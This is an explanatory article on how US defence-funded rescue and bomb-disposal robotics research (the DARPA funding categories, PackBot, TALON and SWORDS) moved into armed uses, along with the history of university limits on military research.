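# Military-funded humanitarian robotics and its path into weapons

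## Defence research money and the ways a robot becomes a weapon

Military-funded humanitarian robotics is the branch of robotics in which defence agencies pay universities and companies to build machines that help people, such as robots that search collapsed buildings, carry supplies, move the wounded or share a task with a human partner. It has grown since the 1990s, mostly in the United States. Some of the robots, and some of the companies, software and people behind them, later became part of armed systems, while others never did. The first step in telling these cases apart is to look at the funding, because the Pentagon labels its research spending by how close the work is to equipment that soldiers can use.

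### Who pays, and for what

Three American funders recur in this history. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays outside teams for high-risk projects. The Office of Naval Research funds science for the Navy and Marine Corps. The Army Research Laboratory (ARL) employs its own scientists and joins long alliances with universities. ARL describes its purpose as fundamental research "to accelerate delivery of war-winning, disruptive technologies for tomorrow's Army". Its eleven fields of expertise include Humans in Complex Systems, which suits work on people and robots, and Terminal Effects, the study of what a munition does to its target.

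These agencies and the rest of the Pentagon have a large influence on American engineering. The Pentagon paid for half of all federal research and development in fiscal 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The 2024 edition reported that the Pentagon provided 58% of federal research money at universities in electrical engineering, 47% in mechanical engineering and 46% in computer science. Roboticists work in these departments, so those who want federal money will probably deal with the Pentagon at some point.

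The Pentagon sorts this spending into numbered categories, from 6.1 for basic research to 6.7 for upgrades to equipment already in service, with a later addition, 6.8, for software pilots. The descriptions below condense the official definitions, which the National Academies' *U.S. Army Futures Command Research Program Realignment* (2022) reprints. The shares come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the annual list of every unclassified research line. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.)

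| Category | What the money buys | Share, fiscal 2025 | Share, fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Basic research | Knowledge, with no specific product in mind | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| 6.2 Applied research | Ways to meet a recognised military need, short of developing a system | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| 6.3 Advanced technology development | Components and prototypes for field experiments | 6.8% | 5.1% |
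| 6.4 Component development and prototypes | Prototype trials in realistic conditions | 24.9% | 30.2% |
| 6.5 System development and demonstration | Engineering and testing before full production | 16.7% | 14.1% |
| 6.6 Management support | Test ranges, laboratories, staff | 8.9% | 4.0% |
| 6.7 Operational system development | Upgrades to systems in service or approved for production | 35.9% | 38.6% |

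Basic and applied research together received about $8.9 billion of the $143.3 billion defence research and development budget in fiscal 2025, or 6%. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $8.2 billion out of $343.7 billion, or 2.4%. Much of the fall in share comes from the total more than doubling. A single 6.4 line, for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, makes up $54.6 billion of the request, up from $226 million the year before. That is more than six times the request for basic and applied research, although all but $1 billion of the group's money depends on mandatory funding outside the ordinary annual appropriation.

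Early research would also shrink in dollars. The University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026) puts the proposed cuts from fiscal 2026 at $207 million for basic research and $1.07 billion for applied research, with more than half of the applied cut falling on the Army. Within the Army's applied research budget, the Department of War wants to raise the Lethality Technology line from $176 million to $232 million. Humanitarian Demining, a 6.3 line, would drop from $36 million to under $8 million. Aerospace America reported in April 2026 that the Air Force and Space Force would also move money from early research to late-stage work.

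The categories matter for tracing robots because DARPA's own budget stops at 6.3, apart from management costs. DARPA can pay for a prototype and a field experiment, but it has no ordinary budget line for turning the result into a fielded vehicle. Somebody else has to take the project over, such as an Army programme office, a Navy command or a company with private money. When a government office takes over, the handover usually leaves a budget line or a contract that an outsider can look up.

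### What counts as a weapon

In export control, dual use means having both civilian and military uses. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, prefer a wider sense that covers any well-meant work with a harmful secondary use. The narrower sense is more useful here because nearly every mobile robot meets the wider one, which also blurs the difference between military robots as unlike as an army's stretcher carrier and its gun platform.

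Lethal use means using a robot to injure or kill, or as a working part of a system that does. This includes carrying a weapon or finding its targets. A robot that evacuates casualties under fire is military but not lethal. Robots used for sensing are harder to classify. Mobility Engineering Technology's *How the US Army is Advancing Research in Robotics, AI and Autonomy* reported that ARL and its partners have combined generative AI with robots for battle damage assessment, which means judging what an attack destroyed. Such a robot becomes part of a weapon system if commanders use its findings to decide whether to fire again, but not if they use them to plan repairs to a bridge.

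Carnegie Mellon University's School of Computer Science separates "weapons" from "non-weapons" research, and it has counted Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as non-weapons work because the university mounted no weapon on it. That test covers only what a laboratory builds, but lethal use depends on what anyone later does with the machine.

Capability drift is the movement of a robot, design, method or team from a non-lethal purpose to lethal use, whether or not anyone planned it. It happens by five transfer routes:

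- New payload: somebody mounts a weapon on a machine with another job, as Dallas police did in July 2016 when they killed a gunman with explosives on a bomb-disposal robot.
- Changed programme: the sponsor keeps the project and rewrites its purpose, as when an army orders a vehicle to carry infantry packs and then adds a gun mount to the requirements for the next version.
- New customers: a company that lived on research grants and inspection work signs its first contract with an infantry command.
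- Reuse of published work: Ukrainian manufacturers, as Righetti and Boulanin note, build kamikaze drones with Betaflight, an open-source flight controller.
- People moving: a doctoral student who learned on a rescue grant how to make legs cross rubble takes a job on an armed vehicle.

One robot can take several of these routes at once, since a new customer often asks for a new payload. The routes differ in who could block them. A manufacturer can refuse a buyer, at least for direct sales. Nobody can recall a published algorithm, and it can legally be shared abroad because the fundamental research exclusion exempts results intended for open publication from most US export controls. A university has even less control over where its graduates work.

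### How strong the evidence is

The evidence that rescue research became a weapon is strong when the rescue robot itself was armed, or when a contract, budget document or official statement links the research to the weapon. It is moderate when the same team or company worked on both but no document shows that the research contributed to the weapon. It is weak when the two projects share only a technique.

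Shared techniques get a weak grade, even though critics of military funding often rely on them, because two projects can use the same technique without either depending on the other. A rescue robot and an armed scout both have to map unfamiliar buildings and keep their balance on stairs, so their engineers may have read the same papers. A method that hundreds of laboratories use also can't be traced to a particular funder. Righetti and Boulanin make a related distinction when they call a theoretical paper less "misuse-ready" than a mature software package, which a stranger can run with little extra engineering. Shared code is therefore stronger evidence than a shared idea, and an armed system that runs a rescue project's software is linked to that project as strongly as one that uses its chassis.

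The scale grades only the link to military use. For example, the Robot Operating System (ROS) is an open software toolkit that its developers intended for civilian robots, and ROS-M, a version for military robots, is based on it. This is strong evidence that ROS moved into military use, but it doesn't show which robots running ROS-M injure people, if any do.

Official records do little to settle such questions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, uses the word "transition" for the passage of technology from research to military users. In *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), GAO tried to measure how often the agency's research made this transition, but found that DARPA defined and assessed its outcomes too inconsistently for reliable reporting across 150 completed programmes. In an earlier review of other Pentagon transition programmes,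 GAO found that most managers stopped tracking a project once it had moved on, so its final use often went unrecorded. Richardson, Larriva and Tennyson compiled their own list, in *Transitioning DARPA Technology*, of 124 DARPA programmes that had reached military customers. But neither GAO's definition nor a list based on it separates lethal uses, such as bombs, from others, such as bandages.

### Was it ever drift?

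An obvious objection is that "drift" is the wrong word, because it implies that nobody intended the outcome. A defence agency that pays for a walking robot wants it for defence, and if the robot ends up carrying a rifle, the agency's money served its purpose. On this view, only the researchers were surprised, and they should have expected it.

American law supports the objection. Under the U.S. Code's *Research and Engineering Generally* chapter, the Pentagon may not finance a research project unless the responsible secretary considers it "of potential interest" to the department. A 1970 law had set a stricter test, a "potential relationship to a military function or operation", which Congress loosened in the early 1990s. The U.S. Code chapter also requires officials in charge of science programmes, including DARPA's director, to run them in a way that helps research move to later stages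 of development.

Work labelled "basic research" can still have a purpose. The official definition of 6.1 work excludes specific applications but ties the work to "long-term national security needs" and lists mobility, navigation, and guidance and control among the military capabilities that may follow. The National Academies' *Assessment of Department of Defense Basic Research* (2005) reports that managers and the assessment committee agreed it would be inappropriate to refuse basic research money because a researcher already had an application in mind. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024), a study of Pentagon funding calls, argues that the label shelters researchers from moral questions that their work ought to raise.

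All this establishes military intent but not lethal intent, and the objection depends on treating them as the same. "Potential interest" is a low bar, since armies have an interest in food, bandages, fuel and weather forecasts. The Army's fiscal 2027 request for applied research includes $149 million for medical technology, and an agency can want a casualty robot because it wants to move casualties. The parties to one grant can also have different intentions. The programme manager may have a weapon in mind while the professor is thinking about earthquakes, or the manager may be thinking about stretchers when a company neither of them has met buys the design. "Drift" is a fair description of the second case but a misleading one of the first. The definition above therefore doesn't specify whether the weapon was planned, which has to be judged case by case.

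Some projects state their military purpose openly. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) describes STEADFAST, a Dutch project on teams of people and drone swarms. Its full title names both "Military and First Responder Operations", so anyone who joined it knew that the armed forces were meant to benefit. Most older American projects stated their purposes less plainly, and three kinds of document help to reconstruct them.

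The earliest sign of intent is the solicitation, the public call to which researchers respond. A call that asks for automatic target recognition, or for a mounting point able to take a weapon's recoil, points to a plan for a weapon. A passing reference to the battlefield shows much less, because Pentagon calls routinely make them. Some calls fall in between. An Army Research Office call for basic research on laser sensing, addressed to historically Black colleges, mentioned that the results "could be used" to support field artillery targeting. The office had clearly considered a lethal use, but mentioning a possible use in a funding call does not establish that a weapons programme existed.

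A project's transition partner is the military office it names as the likely recipient of its results. According to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015), GAO linked successful DARPA transitions to four factors, including military or commercial demand and work with partners such as potential federal buyers. Naming a partner at the outset is good evidence that somebody planned a transfer, and the partner's job indicates its purpose. A medical command suggests evacuation, while an infantry weapons office suggests a weapon. ARL's Catalyst Pathfinder programme connects Army units with universities and companies from the start. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Research Laboratory Wins 2025 Science and Technology Reinvention Laboratory*, it produced more than 40 prototypes, ten of which became fielded technology. One is a sensor package that drones deliver for the 101st Airborne Division. The transfer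 to soldiers was clearly planned, but whether its use is lethal depends on what the sensors look for and who acts on the data.

Later contracts are the third source, and their dates and signatories matter as much as their contents. If the office named in the original call contracts to arm a 6.3 prototype within a year or two, the weapon was more likely planned. An unplanned transfer is more likely if there is a ten-year gap, a change of ownership and a weapon from a third company. Contracts can mislead, though, because a funder may have hoped for an armed version for years before it found the money, and no contract would show that.

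Secrecy limits what any of these documents can prove. Classified programmes took $35.3 billion of the Pentagon's research budget in fiscal 2025, about a quarter of the total, and the published list gives their cost but not their purpose. The Army's basic research budget contains no classified line, so a university's own grant is usually open to inspection, but the project that used its results may not be. The presence of a plan in the public record is therefore stronger evidence than its absence.

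## Universities set limits on military research, 1950–1989

A university's Pentagon grant is usually open to inspection, partly because many universities decided against secret work on campus. Others refused to work on weapons, or for armed forces at all. Scientists, students and occupying armies shaped these rules in the four decades after the Second World War, before defence agencies began paying for rescue robots. The laboratories that later built such robots inherited the rules.

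### Japan and Germany after the war

The oldest rules come from countries that lost the Second World War. In 1946 the occupying forces banned military research at the Technical University of Berlin, whose engineers had worked on the V2 rocket. In *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025), Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, who campaign for civil clauses, call this ban the first one. A civil clause (*Zivilklausel* in German) is a university's commitment to do research only for civilian or peaceful purposes. The label is generous, since the university did not choose the ban. The second clause on their list, from 1956 at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, also followed Allied pressure, this time on the West German government.

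The modern civil clause, which a university adopts by its own vote, dates from 1986. That year the academic senate of the University of Bremen rejected any participation in research with military uses or aims, and called on the university's members to turn down topics and money that could serve armament. The Technical University of Berlin reaffirmed its own ban in 1991, this time by senate vote. Altmann and colleagues count more than 70 German universities and research institutions that now have a civil clause.

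The Science Council of Japan, a national body of researchers founded in 1949, declared in 1950 that it would never engage in research for war purposes. It issued a similar statement in 1967, after news that the US Army had helped pay for a physics conference in Japan. The 1967 statement used the phrase "military purposes", which is broader because it also covers what an army does in peacetime.

The Council could not enforce either statement, so any ban had to come from the universities. Successive presidents of the University of Tokyo told its governing council in 1959 and 1967 that the university would not do military research. The policy still applied in the 2010s, when some of the university's roboticists resigned to take DARPA money. Governments and universities in both countries have reopened the question since 2015.

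### Stanford, MIT and Pennsylvania

In the United States, the dispute began over secrecy. After the war "practically all universities banned secret work from their campuses", according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), but some secret work continued. In 1966 Stanford's administration admitted under pressure that its electronics laboratories had been running a surveillance study for the CIA for eight years, alongside classified contracts for the armed services. According to Leslie's *The Cold War and American Science* (1993), Frederick Terman, who had built up Stanford's engineering school, defended the contracts by arguing that academic freedom included a professor's freedom to take secret work. He added that Harvard publicly banned such work but let professors do it as consultants or through joint programmes with MIT. After a year's study,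 a Stanford faculty subcommittee largely accepted the existing arrangements.

That compromise soon broke down during the Vietnam War. On 9 April 1969 protesters seized Stanford's Applied Electronics Laboratory and held it for nine days. On 24 April the academic senate passed guidelines that effectively ended classified research on campus, and about $2 million in contracts no longer qualified. One laboratory closed that autumn, and 25 of its staff moved to the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), taking $800,000 in contracts with them.

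SRI was a contract research organisation that Stanford had founded in 1946. In 1969 it held $28.7 million in military contracts, compared with the university's $16.4 million, and its engineers were building Shakey, an early mobile robot, with DARPA money. Most members of a faculty-student committee wanted Stanford to let SRI buy itself out under covenants against chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other "morally offensive" research. A minority wanted the university to take control of the institute and redirect its work. In May 1969 the trustees rejected both proposals and chose to separate from SRI without restricting its research. The protest had removed secret research from the campus, but the university gave up its say over SRI's larger military programme.

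MIT went through a similar separation. Time's *Universities* reported in late 1969 that MIT had received $108 million from the Pentagon in a year, more than any other university, but that only $17 million of it paid for research on campus. Most of the rest went to two off-campus laboratories whose work was largely classified. The Lincoln Laboratory had developed a radar that could find Viet Cong fighters under jungle foliage, and the Instrumentation Laboratory had designed the guidance system for the multiple warheads of the Navy's Poseidon missile.

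An MIT panel of faculty, students and administrators proposed that the laboratories add civilian projects, reduce secret ones and refuse "actual development of a prototype weapons system" except in a grave national emergency. The faculty voted 450 to 11 to try these changes. The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported that MIT president Howard Johnson then announced that the Instrumentation Laboratory's contract for Polaris and Poseidon guidance would lapse. Johnson also doubted that MIT could find enough money for the changes.

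Charles Stark Draper, the laboratory's founder, did not object to research on cities but asked, "why tear down what we've already built up?" In The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969), he predicted that a shortage of civilian funding would lead some researchers to leave MIT for better-paid work. Johnson announced in May 1970 that MIT would separate from the whole laboratory, which became an independent nonprofit company, named after Draper, on 1 July 1973. MIT kept the Lincoln Laboratory because its research was "not so close to the hardware", according to a vice president quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs*.

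The missile work continued under the new owner. In its own history, Draper says its relationship with the Navy began with Polaris in 1957 and continues today. When Wiltshire revisited the laboratory in 1980 in *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*, nuclear guidance dominated its priorities and many scholars still had ties to it.

The University of Pennsylvania was the majority owner of the University City Science Center, a research company it shared with other institutions in the region. According to the University of Pennsylvania Archives, the Center's executive committee confirmed in March 1967 that one of the Center's functions was to take on projects that did not fit its members' research policies, for security or other reasons. A month later, about 150 students occupied the president's office, and the trustees ended two classified contracts on the campus itself. The Pennsylvania Gazette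 identifies the two, Spice Rack and Summit, as biological-warfare projects.

Students returned in February 1969 for a six-day sit-in, demanding an end to war research at the Science Center and help for the residents whose homes its construction had destroyed. The trustees' settlement, reprinted in the University of Pennsylvania Archives' *The 1969 College Hall Sit-In*, covered housing and the community's consent to new building but did not limit weapons research. In April, the Center's board promised to reject any project aimed at the "destruction or incapacitation of human life". This was the closest any American rule of 1969 came to a ban on lethal use. But it applied to a project's purpose, so a machine designed to carry supplies would have passed, even if a later owner armed it.

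### The Mansfield Amendment

While universities were deciding which defence money to refuse, Congress barred the Pentagon from funding any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". This restriction, Section 203 of the fiscal 1970 defence act, is known as the Mansfield Amendment after Senate Majority Leader Mike Mansfield.

According to Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research*, Senator Mansfield objected that the Pentagon planned to spend $311 million on basic research of the kind universities do, more than the $277 million at the National Science Foundation, the civilian agency for such work. He wanted to cut the Pentagon's figure to at most a quarter of the foundation's, not to stop weapons research.

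The Pentagon first replied that its projects were already relevant and that it expected no new kind of review. When Mansfield objected, Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard told project managers to write a statement linking every new project to a military function and to end any project that had no such link. Donald MacArthur, a senior research official, said it was very difficult to link a project to a specific function in one step, "but I could show it in three steps", a standard that would exclude very little. Some researchers worried that because of the paperwork they might have to defend, in front of militant students, the military usefulness of work they had previously called pure.

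The effect of the amendment (Section 203) is hard to separate from that of ordinary budget cuts. An Air Force official told Physics Today, in *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203*, that the doubtful projects were worth far less than the savings the service had to make anyway, so it used the amendment mainly to decide which programmes to cut. The National Science Foundation promised no special treatment for displaced projects. The House voted in May 1970 to drop the amendment, and later that year Congress replaced it with the looser "potential relationship" test.

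The amendment had mixed effects for people who wanted to keep research away from weapons. It discouraged the Pentagon from funding research with no clear military use, but it also required the projects that were still funded to have a military justification on file. A professor studying how legs keep their balance could no longer take Pentagon money unless someone explained how the Army would use the research.

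### Three kinds of rule and one rescue robot

The limits barred secret research, weapons research or military money. Stanford's 1969 guidelines applied to secret research. The MIT panel's proposal and the Science Center's promise applied to weapons research, but the MIT proposal covered only prototypes, while the Science Center's promise covered work at any stage. Tokyo's ban and Bremen's clause were broader, and in practice they ruled out most defence ministry money.

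Suppose a university laboratory wants to build a legged robot that searches collapsed buildings. The table shows four versions of the project and the result under each kind of rule.

| Version of the project | No secret research | No weapons research | No military money |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA pays, and the team publishes its results | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| DARPA pays, and classifies the results | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
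| DARPA pays for a version with a gun mount, and the team publishes its results | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The National Science Foundation pays, the team publishes its results, and a company later arms the design | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A ban on secret research is easy to apply, but it still allows a university to develop weapons, such as a gun mount, if it publishes every detail. Penn conducts no classified research on campus in 2026, but its robotics professors have received millions of dollars in Pentagon grants, according to 34th Street Magazine's *In the GRASP of Death*.

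A weapons rule addresses the right question but requires somebody to predict how others will use a machine. The MIT panel faced this problem in 1969. All its members thought the Poseidon work had become improper for a university laboratory, but they split over vertical-takeoff aircraft. Most defended the project because such aircraft could carry passengers between cities and no production prototype was close. Noam Chomsky, the MIT linguist and antiwar activist, replied that the aircraft would mainly help put down insurgencies in countries under American influence. Both predictions were reasonable, and the panel could not use the rule to choose between them.

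A ban on military money avoids the guesswork, because an administrator only has to check who is paying. It also answers a concern raised by an MIT committee that began work in 1986, when the Strategic Defense Initiative for shooting down missiles was dividing campuses. The committee warned that taking Pentagon money "may imply support" for disputed national policies, according to MIT News. But of the three rules, a ban costs a field like robotics the most funding. It also allows the last project in the table, in which the robot becomes a weapon although no defence agency paid for the research. None of the rules of this period prevented that, because they governed what a university did and not how others used its results.

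### Did the money steer the science?

A ban on military money makes most sense if the sponsor influences what scientists study. Historians of American physics have argued since the 1980s about whether it does, with Paul Forman and Daniel Kevles taking the two main positions.

In 1987, Forman argued that physicists who did basic research for the military had only "the illusion of autonomy" and were "far more used by rather than using American society". Wang's *The politics of big science in the Cold War* sets these phrases beside Kevles's opposing view. Forman based his argument partly on the scale of the funding. His figures, reproduced in Kaiser's *Cold War Classroom* (2020), put the military's share of the money for academic physics research at 96% in 1949 and 98% in 1954. The rest of his evidence came from the research itself. According to Weisel's *Properties and Phenomena* (2008), Forman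 argued that military funding and secrecy deeply affected work on lasers, solids and quantum electronics, while the scientists continued to think of their work as disinterested.

In *Cold war and hot physics*, Kevles accepts that defence agencies were the main patrons of physics but points out that the field flourished under them. He notes that particle physics, which had little to offer weapons designers, grew alongside microelectronics, which was very useful to them. According to Kevles, most physicists welcomed the arrangement. A science advisory committee created in 1951 also gave them influence over their patron and access to the White House, where they helped speed up missile development.

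The accelerators at Stanford fit Kevles's account. The Office of Naval Research paid for four of them, and the physicists preferred it to the Atomic Energy Commission because it left universities more freedom. Wang found that their 1957 proposal for a two-mile successor gave almost no reason beyond its value to particle physics. Other cases fit Forman's account better. According to Physics Today, a 2015 article by the historian Benjamin Wilson argues that the hope of shooting down missiles with lasers in the early 1960s gave rise to the field of nonlinear optics.

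Scientists' own testimony can't settle the matter, because a physicist may have chosen a problem freely from a range that the sponsor had already narrowed. Graduate students at Stanford found a hint of this in 1969, when they compiled a file of about 100 Pentagon contracts and compared the professors' descriptions with those of the officials monitoring the same work. The professors described broad scientific questions, while the officials mostly described what the armed forces could do with the answers. In Leslie's account, the Army's chief scientist told the students that basic research, "like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder". The comparison shows that one contract can serve two agendas, but not which agenda would have prevailed if they had conflicted.

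The later fall in Pentagon funding offers a better test. Under political pressure, the Pentagon's funding of university research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s, and it never fully recovered. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) found that the cuts led to fewer university scientists, fewer doctorates and less research. Young scientists who had Pentagon funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry, much as Draper had predicted. The American lead narrowed in fields that the Pentagon had driven, which supports Forman on one point, since those fields had depended on a military sponsor. But research also shrank overall, because the military had been paying for science that civilian funders did not take over. That is closer to Kevles's view.

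## Rescue and bomb-disposal robots, 1997–2016

In 1997 DARPA began the Tactical Mobile Robotics programme, which paid companies and universities to build robots that one or two soldiers could carry in backpacks. Most of the American university rules of the 1960s would have allowed this work. The roboticist Robin Murphy wrote in *Trial by Fire* (2004) that the robots were intended for hostage rescue and military search and rescue, with a clear second use in civilian disasters. In 2007 the Army sent three small tracked robots with machine guns to Iraq. They were a version of the TALON, which had worked in the ruins of the World Trade Center alongside robots from DARPA's programme.

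### DARPA's programme and the PackBot

According to WIRED's *The New Mobile Infantry* (2002), the programme started with ten contractors and a five-year budget of $50 million. John Blitch, a Special Forces officer who had joined the rescue effort after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, took charge a year later. He funded 25 large projects and more than a dozen small ones, and the programme produced 43 prototypes.

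iRobot, an MIT spin-off, badly needed the money. Its founders were not sure they could make the payroll when one of them, Helen Greiner, showed a small robot called Pebbles at a lecture. A Special Forces operator in the audience got the company into a military exercise in Colorado, in which soldiers had to film mock nuclear missiles without a sentry noticing the robot. Most military robots then weighed thousands of pounds, according to Defense One's *What Happens When Your Bomb-Defusing Robot Becomes a Weapon*, but iRobot's entry weighed less than 30 and stayed hidden. Within months DARPA gave the company a contract worth almost $740,000, and about $1.2 million more followed in 1998.

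Universities helped to build the next prototype as part of a consortium with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). iRobot, then trading as IS Robotics, made the vehicle, while Carnegie Mellon University worked on perception, Oak Ridge National Laboratory on maps and the University of Southern California on the operator's controls (JPL, 1998). NASA describes the resulting robot, Urbie, as the official prototype of the PackBot. DARPA (2004) also credits the programme with the PackBot, so there is strong evidence that this research produced a military robot.

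The PackBot could climb stairs, turn itself upright and survive a ten-foot drop onto concrete, and it had six sockets for payloads. In one demonstration video it dragged a stretcher to a wounded soldier under fire, and medics then pulled the soldier to safety. But WIRED reported that other machines in development at DARPA-backed companies and laboratories could carry weapons. Blitch told the magazine that "a robot is not a weapon" and that he did not want to become known as "the father of weaponized robots".

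### The World Trade Center

Blitch filed his retirement papers on 10 September 2001. After the attacks the next day, he loaded a set of the programme's robots into his truck, drove to New York and asked colleagues to bring more. Teams came from iRobot, Foster-Miller (maker of the TALON), a Navy laboratory and the University of South Florida, where Murphy led the team. This was the first known use of robots for urban search and rescue. The teams used them to look for victims and for routes into the basements, where survivors seemed most likely to be.

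During the rescue phase, which lasted until 21 September, only three robot models worked on the rubble pile. Two were shoebox-sized, tether-powered machines made by Inuktun for inspecting ducts and pipes. The other was Foster-Miller's Solem, a 15-kilogram bomb-disposal robot. Federal search teams turned down the PackBot because it was obviously an early prototype. Its operators tried it unofficially for a few hours in damaged buildings nearby, where mud on a staircase stopped it.

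Rescuers called the robots out eight times and used them on four of those callouts, to search eight voids. The average run lasted less than seven minutes. The robots went 5 to 20 metres into the pile, while a camera on a pole reached about 2 metres. They found no survivors but did find several sets of human remains. In one video from inside a hollow steel beam, searchers recognised one set of remains but missed two more, which firefighters in Florida noticed when they later reviewed the tape.

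One Inuktun robot lost a rubber track, probably because heat had softened it, and a metal rod jammed the track of another. The Solem lost radio contact seven minutes into its only search, and the safety rope broke when its operators tried to pull it out. Operators steered every robot by hand. DARPA's contractors had written software that let Urbie right itself after a fall, but the software would not run on the newer PackBot. The programme's research on autonomy therefore contributed little to the search.

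On 24 September Army bomb-disposal technicians from Picatinny Arsenal, the Army's weapons development centre in New Jersey, took over most of the work. Their leader, Sergeant First Class David Platt, described the work in *The Use of Robots as a Search Tool*. Crews could now also use the larger TALON, which moved debris and recovered victims' belongings with its gripper. They also strapped gas sensors to the robots before people entered confined spaces. Murphy disputes Platt's account of the days before his team arrived, but not his account of the phase he led.

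### Bomb disposal in Iraq and Afghanistan

Soldiers began using PackBots in Afghanistan in 2002, mostly to check tunnels for booby traps. Roadside bombs in Iraq then created a far larger demand. The Robotic Systems Joint Project Office's *NDIA Briefing* (2007) gives the number of ground robots in the two wars each year and describes how their work changed.

| Year | Robots | Main work |
|---|---|---|
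| 2003 | 22 | Afghanistan only; 12 were PackBots |
| 2004 | 162 | Bomb disposal |
| 2005 | 1,800 | Mine clearing and security added |
| 2006 | 4,000 | Route clearance; development of armed versions |
| 2007 | 5,000 | Route clearance; trials by special forces; armed robots in the field |

Standard procedure was to send a robot first. Technicians walked up to the device in a bomb suit only where the terrain stopped the robot. In Iraq in 2006, robots went on 30,000 missions, and their operators found and cleared 11,100 bombs. During those missions, 150 robots were destroyed, one for every 200 missions. When insurgents began burying the wires that robots had been cutting, the Pentagon asked iRobot for a version that could dig. In October 2011 the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office still counted about 1,100 robots of the PackBot family and 1,000 of the TALON family in combat.

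### TALON becomes SWORDS

The idea of arming a TALON came from a bomb-disposal unit in the field, which wanted to clear cave entrances of bombs and enemy fighters. According to Sebasto's *Lightweight Remotely Operated Weapon Systems* (2005), a sergeant at Picatinny took it on as a "boot strap project" and had two demonstrators ready in little more than a month. The demonstrators used a strengthened TALON arm, a rocket launcher and a six-barrel grenade launcher.

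The sergeant was probably Platt, who later worked for the Transportation Security Administration. The agency's bulletin, TSA's *News & Happenings* (2008), credits him with inventing the armed robot in 2003. It says the Army asked him to arm a robot because his work at the World Trade Center had impressed the Army. The profile is weak evidence of the Army's motives because it comes from his employer, but it fits Sebasto's account. If the profile is right, the weapon project gained an inventor from the rescue work but no new technology.

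After trials with an infantry brigade, the Army replaced the improvised launchers with a version called SWORDS, the Special Weapons Observation Reconnaissance Direct-Action System. Its main addition was the TRAP, an off-the-shelf remote gun mount that could aim without moving the robot's body. It took a standard rifle, machine gun or .50-calibre sniper rifle without modification. The operator watched through five cameras and sights, and drove the robot, armed the gun and fired it over a radio link with a range of one kilometre in clear line of sight. Development cost about $2 million, and each robot about $200,000. Sebasto told the Los Angeles Times, in *Army’s Latest Recruits for Iraq*, that existing parts could "create a revolutionary capability".

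The Army planned to send 18 of the armed robots to Iraq in spring 2005, but halted safety testing that year because the design needed changes. Engineers still had to prove that the gun stayed safe when the radio link failed and that the operator would know the link had failed. In 2008, the speculative-fiction magazine Strange Horizons ran a critical history of the project, based partly on interviews by Wired's Noah Schachtman, which reported that the robot had sometimes taken as long as eight seconds to obey a command. The engineers made it ignore any command that arrived late and added a switch that shut it down. Delay was a serious risk in Iraq, where American troops jammed radio signals to stop insurgents from setting off bombs.

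Three SWORDS robots joined the 3rd Infantry Division in Iraq in 2007. Army leaders would not let them patrol, so soldiers kept them in fixed positions behind sandbags. In Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, Foster-Miller vice president Robert Quinn complained that the Army might as well have put the gun on a tripod. Kevin Fahey, who ran the Army's ground combat systems, said that the turret had moved without a command. The gun had never fired by itself, but "everybody lost confidence in it". Foster-Miller denied that any such movement had happened in Iraq. It acknowledged only three movement faults in earlier American tests, which it traced to a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a motor that shut down to avoid overheating.

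The brigade's commander asked for 20 more, according to StrategyPage's *The Cylons Among Us* (2007). The Army authorised the purchase of 80, but its acquisition office did not request the funding.

SWORDS probably never fired in combat. Strange Horizons reports that the Army never allowed the three robots to fire a shot. TSA and Defense Industry Daily's *RadioShack Replaced* also mention a deployment with the 5th Special Forces Group in Iraq, but neither reports any shooting there. The evidence that TALON became a weapon is still strong, because guarding a position with a machine gun is lethal use as defined earlier, and the Army's own briefing documents the conversion from bomb disposal.

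### MAARS and iRobot's armed machines

Foster-Miller's parent company, QinetiQ, later sold a larger robot, MAARS (Modular Advanced Armed Robotic System), which its engineers designed from the start to carry weapons. The first one went to Iraq for testing in June 2008. It could carry a machine gun or non-lethal devices such as a dazzling laser. Quinn told AFCEA, the military communications association, that several parts of the military wanted it to help defend bases. Defense Industry Daily later noted that MAARS had not yet been widely deployed in combat.

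iRobot also experimented with weapons. In 2007 it unveiled a robot with a gun from the company Metal Storm that could fire 16 rounds a second, but nobody used it in the field. It also built RED OWL, a PackBot for detecting snipers, which counts as lethal use if soldiers shoot at what it finds. Picatinny was already linking detection to a weapon in 2005, using microphones on a vehicle to locate a sniper and turn a remote-controlled gun towards the sound.

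According to Inknowvation, iRobot was developing the 300-pound Warrior robot to pull casualties out of combat, haul equipment or carry weapons. Greiner, who left iRobot in 2008, later told Defense One that she accepted armed robots as long as a person pulled the trigger.

### The Dallas killing

In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and injured nine other people (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*). When negotiations failed, the police chief asked for a plan that would not expose anyone else to gunfire. Officers fixed a pound of C4 explosive to the arm of a Remotec Andros Mark 5A-1, a wheeled robot that the department had bought for bomb disposal. They drove the robot down the hallway where the gunman was hiding and set off the charge, which killed him but left the robot working.

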